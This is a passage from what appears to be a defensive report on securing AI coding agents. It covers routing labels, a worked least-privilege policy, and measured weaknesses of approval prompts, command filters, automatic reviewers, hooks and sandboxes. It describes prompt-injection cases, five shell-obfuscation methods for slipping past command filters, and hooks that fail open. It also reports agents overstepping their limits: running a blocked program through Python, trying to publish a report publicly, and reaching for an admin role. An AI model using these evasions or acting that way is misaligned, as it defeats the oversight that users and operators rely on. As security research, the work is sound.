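A request may then go to a model only if the model's provider and every router on the path are cleared for that label. The label can't drop during a session because the earlier text is still in the context. A summary of that text should keep the label too. The agent needs a new session to use a cheaper, less trusted model again. A second label can record whether the text is trustworthy. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes FIDES, a system that uses both kinds of label to control an agent's actions.

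*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) explains that when a router uses sensitivity labels to choose a model, someone who sees only the logs or bills can learn which requests were sensitive. Using one route for a whole project, instead of choosing one for each request, would reveal less.

An agent's tools should also depend on the model handling the request. A model that does badly in injection tests should get fewer tools, perhaps only those for reading. Model size is the wrong basis for this choice, because within two model families that Xu and colleagues tested, attacks on undefended agents succeeded more often as the models got larger.

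Backup models have to follow the same rules. Before a backup answers, the harness should check its clearance and remove any tools it isn't allowed to use. If no permitted model is available, the task should stop. A router that switches models on its own can bypass this check, so the harness should turn off automatic switching or send the router a list of permitted models. A dishonest router can ignore the list, so the organisation should not send sensitive data through a router it doesn't trust.

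### A worked policy

In a hypothetical example, a company with private source code and a public bug tracker wants an agent to read each new report and propose a fix. Giving one agent the whole job would create the lethal trifecta, so the company splits it between a reader, which turns the report into a short form, and a fixer, which works on the code. The reader normally uses model A, which is cheap and available through an outside router. The fixer uses model B, which did better in the company's injection tests.

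| Permission | Reader | Fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest data label | Public | Internal |
| Permitted models | A through the router; B directly, as a backup | B directly, with no backup |
| Files it can read | None | A fresh copy of one repository, with no credentials in it |
| Files it can change | None | Source code and tests, but not build settings, dependency lists or agent instruction files |
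| Commands | None | Search, edit and run tests, all inside a sandbox |
| Domains its tools can reach | The bug tracker, through the broker | None |
| Tokens, held by the broker | Read one bug report | Copy one repository; later, open one draft pull request there |
| Expiry | 5 minutes | 10 minutes for copying, 5 minutes for the pull request |

The form has fields for the product version, the affected component, the error message and the steps that reproduce the bug. The last two contain text written by a stranger, so the company must assume that an attacker could take over the fixer too. The fixer then has all three of Meta's properties, so a developer must approve every pull request before it changes the product. Each report gets new sessions and a new copy of the code, so nothing an attacker plants in one job reaches the next.

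Suppose a bug report contains instructions for the agent to download and run a script, then post the project's keys in a public comment. The reader can't run anything, but it may copy the instructions into the form. If the fixer follows them, the download fails because the sandbox has no network. The fixer also can't post the keys, because the copy of the repository contains none and the fixer has no tool for posting comments.

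The attacker could try to have the script run later. The harness stops the fixer from changing the build settings, but the fixer can put the same commands in a test. Permission to run tests therefore lets the fixer run any code it writes, so a list of approved commands would give little protection. The sandbox contains the first run, but the company's build servers also run tests on each pull request. They must do this without secrets or network access until a developer has approved the change. Developers should avoid running the proposed code on their own laptops outside a sandbox.

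The policy can't stop the fixer from writing a subtle weakness into the source code, because changing source code is its job. Whether that weakness reaches customers depends on the tests and the developer who reviews the change.

A hostile router can do little under this policy, since it handles only the reader's traffic. It can copy the bug report, but the report is already public. It can send the request to a worse model or falsify the form, but this gives it no more power over the fixer than an attacker could get by writing a bug report. If the router forges a tool call, the harness rejects the call, because the reader's only tool fetches the one report the harness has already selected. The router could also inflate the bill, so the company should set a spending limit on its gateway key.

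The result would be much worse if the fixer used the same router, because the sandbox would not stop the router from copying the private code or altering the fixer's edits. Tests might also miss an altered edit, since the altered Django repair that Luo and colleagues followed through Claude Code passed every test. A direct connection to model B's provider removes the risk from the router, although the provider can still read the code.

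Under this policy, fixes must wait whenever model B is unavailable. The fixer also can't look up documentation online or add a new software package, so some bugs will need a person from the start. A company whose code is already public could loosen the secrecy rules, but it would still need the limits on build settings, keys and network access.

### How this compares with official guidance

Official recommendations agree with most of this approach. Kenney and colleagues summarise the 2025 guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security standards. OWASP advises developers to handle privileged functions in code instead of giving tokens to the model, to grant the narrowest possible rights, and to run tools in the user's own context. Its separate list of MCP risks includes long-lived tokens and secrets that remain in a model's memory or logs, and a broker with short-lived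 tokens addresses both.

The worked policy departs from the advice to run tools in the user's context. It gives the fixer its own identity with fewer rights than any developer, which still keeps it from exceeding the user's rights. But the company then has to record who started each task, or an investigator will see only that "the agent" made a change.

In its generative AI profile, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes prompt injections that a user types from those that arrive in other content, and notes that the effects can spread to connected systems. In the worked example, those systems include the build servers, which run code written by a model even though they never communicate with one.

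## Do approval prompts, command filters and automatic reviewers hold?

None of these controls is reliable enough to protect something valuable by itself. In the largest published comparison, people reading approval prompts stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while an automatic reviewer stopped nearly nine in ten. Filters that match the text of a command can stop accidents, but an attacker can often rewrite the command to get past them.

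### How often people catch a dangerous command

Users approve nearly every action an agent asks about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most commands are safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when a decision covers a whole task.

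Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, six more than the reviewer alone.

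Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the likely cause, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Developers protecting their own systems would probably do better than these testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the study to support making the reviewer the default. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

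Figures from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful command, because the prompt shows the command but not everything it will do. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* (June 2026) describes a project whose ordinary test command first runs a clean-up step that deletes the developer's cloud credentials. The prompt would show only the test command. Some agents also ask for approval of a long script as a whole, so the user can't refuse individual lines.

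### Why matching text fails

A command filter compares a shell command with a list of forbidden or permitted patterns. But the shell, the program that runs the command, first rewrites it by removing quotation marks, replacing variables with their values and running any commands nested inside. The command that runs may therefore differ from the text the filter approved.

Adversa AI used this difference to test 11 popular open-source agents. Its attacks fall into five classes:

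- Quotation marks split up the name of a forbidden program, and the shell then removes them.
- A variable stands in for a space, so the filter treats several words as one.
- A nested command produces the forbidden program's name, or does the damage while the outer command looks harmless.
- The command contains encoded text, which it decodes and passes to a second shell.
- A different program does the same damage, such as a file search tool with an option to delete what it finds.

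The last class needs no disguise and is the hardest to block, because the filter would have to account for every option of every program.

| Agents | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | Match the command's text | Nearly every attack got through: 16 of 16 in OpenCode and 22 of 23 in Goose |
| Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Split the command into words as the shell would, then match | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 got through |
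| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No filter; the user approves | Nothing checks the command once automatic approval is on |
| OpenHands, SWE-agent | Run commands in a container | The user's machine is safe unless somebody selects local mode |
| Continue | Examines what the shell will do with the command | None of 21 ran without a prompt |

Adversa AI reported that attackers could exploit ten of the 11 agents, but that count includes five that had no text filter to defeat. A complete attack also needed automatic execution or local mode, and a model that would issue the command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to delete files but issued the same command when a project file presented it as routine work.

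The command filter in Continue splits each command into words and checks nested commands by the same rules. It asks the user for approval when a command contains variables or passes text to another shell, and it blocks a short list of destructive commands. Some nested commands and unusual program options can still get past it.

Much of this protection depends on the user rejecting dangerous commands when prompted. In live tests of 24 attacks, Continue's default mode blocked each one or requested the user's approval. The command-line version's automatic mode blocked six, and the other 18 ran or would have run. The filter also requests approval for many harmless commands, which is likely to make users less attentive when a dangerous one appears.

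*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested command filters in real harnesses. Agents running GLM-5.2 received ordinary coding tasks, with project files that presented harmful actions as necessary steps. Turning on a command allowlist in six harnesses cut the attack success rate from 98.1% to 50.0% and barely affected the agents' work. With the allowlist on, the rate ranged from 18.3% in Qwen Code to 95.0% in gptme.

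In one Qwen Code run, the command filter rejected an unauthorised checking program, so the agent ran it through Python, which the allowlist permitted. Permitting Python or a similar interpreter is almost the same as permitting every command. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users have rules that do this, and Claude Code's automatic mode ignores those rules.

Lists of forbidden commands did much better, cutting attack success from 41.7% to 1.3% in four harnesses. This is consistent with Adversa AI's results, because Zhu and colleagues' attacks tried to persuade the agent to perform a forbidden action, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to disguise the command. Such lists are therefore useful against an agent's own mistakes and simple attacks, but much less useful against someone who has studied the filter.

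### What an automatic reviewer receives, and what it misses

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model must approve most actions other than reading files and editing files inside the project. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results so that hostile text in them can't reach the reviewer directly.

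Suppose a web page contains instructions for the agent to send a project's passwords to an outside address. The reviewer never receives the page, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it. But the reviewer also lacks useful context. If the agent cancels a job, for example, the reviewer can't check whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up.

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage blocks any doubtful action, and a slower second stage reconsiders the blocked actions. In Anthropic's first published tests, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also approved some harmful actions that the first had caught. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

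In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Codex has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI reports that this agent approves around 99% of those requests and that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. The table also includes detection rates that Claw Times reported for Codex and an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

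| Reviewer | Harmful actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first figures | 52 real cases of exceeding instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code, first figures | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
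| Codex | Synthetic cases of exceeding instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Prompt injection attempts | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, stress test | 128 ambiguous server administration scenarios | 81% |

The tests are too different to rank the products. With only 52 cases, the first figure is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had shared some of its attacks with Anthropic before the improvements, so the 7% may make the reviewer look slightly better than it is. Among attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

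The 81% comes from cases in which it was unclear what the user had authorised, which the reviewer is known to handle poorly. In addition, many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reached the reviewer. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can check them later with version control. But the sandbox escapes that Pillar found in July worked because other programs used a changed project file, which can happen before anyone checks it.

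Anthropic's August figures don't include a new rate for wrongly blocked actions. At the original rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. This is usually tolerable, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach.

A reviewer poorly suited to the actions it checks can block many legitimate ones. *Parallax* (2026) tested a layered checking system on 50 legitimate actions. The system blocked none with its default settings but 18 with its strictest ones. A classifier trained to find injected text caused 14 of those blocks, because it mistook ordinary actions such as sending an email for injections.

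A reviewer's effectiveness also depends on the harness. Zhu and colleagues used the same reviewing model, Qwen3.8-27B, in six harnesses. Attack success averaged 29.2% with the reviewer and 95.6% with automatic approval. But the rate with the reviewer ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex, probably in part because the harnesses ask for approval of different actions. In Qwen Code, the reviewer also cut the share of the work completed from 94.6% to 50.0%. In Gemini CLI, by contrast, attack success was 3.3% with the reviewer, and almost no work was lost.

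All these rates assume an honest connection to the reviewer, since a hostile router or compromised gateway can change its verdict.

### When the check itself breaks

A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. A company could use one to block any command that touches its production database.

By default, a Claude Code hook often fails open, meaning the action goes ahead if the check breaks. A crash or timeout leaves the decision to the normal permission rules, as with the allowlist gate that Crosley described. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the same happens when a hook can't start. A mistyped file name can therefore disable a company's check, with only an error notice to reveal it.

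A hook can detect a problem and still fail to block the call. To block it, the hook must end with exit code 2 or return a valid instruction to deny the call. Many programs report failure with exit code 1, which Claude Code normally treats as an error in the hook and ignores.

Some Claude Code hooks check an action by running a command or contacting a web service. Since version 2.1.295, users can make these hooks fail closed, so that a broken check blocks the action. If a hook uses an MCP tool instead, Claude Code blocks the action when it can't read the tool's response but allows it when the tool's server isn't connected, according to Anthropic.

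Failing open is reasonable for a hook that only keeps a log, because a logging fault shouldn't stop everyone's work. A hook that protects production data should fail closed, because otherwise an attacker can get past it by making it crash or time out. A fault in a hook that fails closed may stop every agent that depends on it, so the company needs a quick way to repair it.

Anthropic warns that the filter that determines which shell commands trigger a hook is only "best-effort", and recommends using permission rules to enforce firm limits. Users who move from a laptop to Claude Code's cloud sessions should check their hooks again, because those sessions don't read the laptop's personal settings file.

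### Limits that persuasion can't change

Limits set by the operating system, the network or an account still hold when a user approves a bad action or hostile text misleads a model. Shaket (2026) argues in *Agent harness engineering* for enforcing permissions this way instead of leaving them to the model.

Zhu and colleagues measured several restrictions that harnesses offer. Some are hard limits, while others depend on the harness applying its own rules correctly.

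| Restriction | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Access only to permitted paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Project marked as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |

Network isolation worked very well, but it also blocked legitimate downloads. In one task, the agent had to install a package that secretly sent data to an attacker. Isolation stopped both the theft and the installation. A separate setup phase like Codex Cloud's would have allowed the package to be installed but would not have prevented the theft.

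The path restrictions cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex, where the restriction is part of the sandbox, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. This may be because Claude Code's setting covered its file tools but not every way a shell command can change a file. The difference between the two tools is a reason for users to test a setting instead of trusting its name.

Users also have to turn on many protections themselves. In a survey of 40 harnesses, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 security features, of which 109 were off by default. Those 109 include automatic approval, which is safer off, but also nearly all the read-only modes.

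Hard limits can't account for intent, however. Sending code to a team's private repository is normal, but sending it to a public one on the same website may be a serious leak. Anthropic says that one of its agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer stopped the attempt, which a network rule permitting the site would have allowed.

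In another case, an agent that needed read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer stopped this too, but an account without the right to assign that role would have stopped it more reliably. A reviewer is most useful when the agent needs a broad permission for its work and only some uses of that permission are harmful.

Claude Code also has "hard denies", which list actions the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These rules prevent the reviewer from mistaking a vague remark for consent. But they are weaker than blocking the connection, because the reviewer still has to recognise the action as forbidden.

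### Defences in combination

Codex uses both a sandbox and an automatic reviewer. OpenAI calls turning on the reviewer "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't widen the sandbox's limits. If the reviewer wrongly approves one request, the limits still apply to later actions. But actions the sandbox already permits get no review, so the agent can still damage the project's own code.

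In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared Codex and Claude Code for Anthropic, running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Automatic review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the 99.3% detection rate reported for Codex's reviewer on a different set of injections. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, which could change the result.

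No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in automatic mode. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09% even with approvals turned off, so this test shows little about how much protection Claude Code's reviewer adds. The test's 72 scenarios are also too few to rule out a weakness that appears in a few per cent of other situations.

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, proposes separating these effects by recording whether the model refused an attack, began it and then stopped, attempted it in full but was blocked by the harness, or succeeded. A single success rate counts the first three outcomes together as failed attacks. Zhu and colleagues don't separate these effects, because they changed one protection at a time and didn't measure how much different combinations would stop.

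For now, a sensible arrangement is to run the agent in a sandbox with accounts that have few permissions, let an automatic reviewer decide on requests to exceed those limits, and save approval prompts for a few irreversible actions. Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves even when its reviewer is on, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends an isolated environment. An organisation should also test this arrangement with the weakest model its router can select, because a strong model may refuse so many attacks that nobody notices how few the harness would block.
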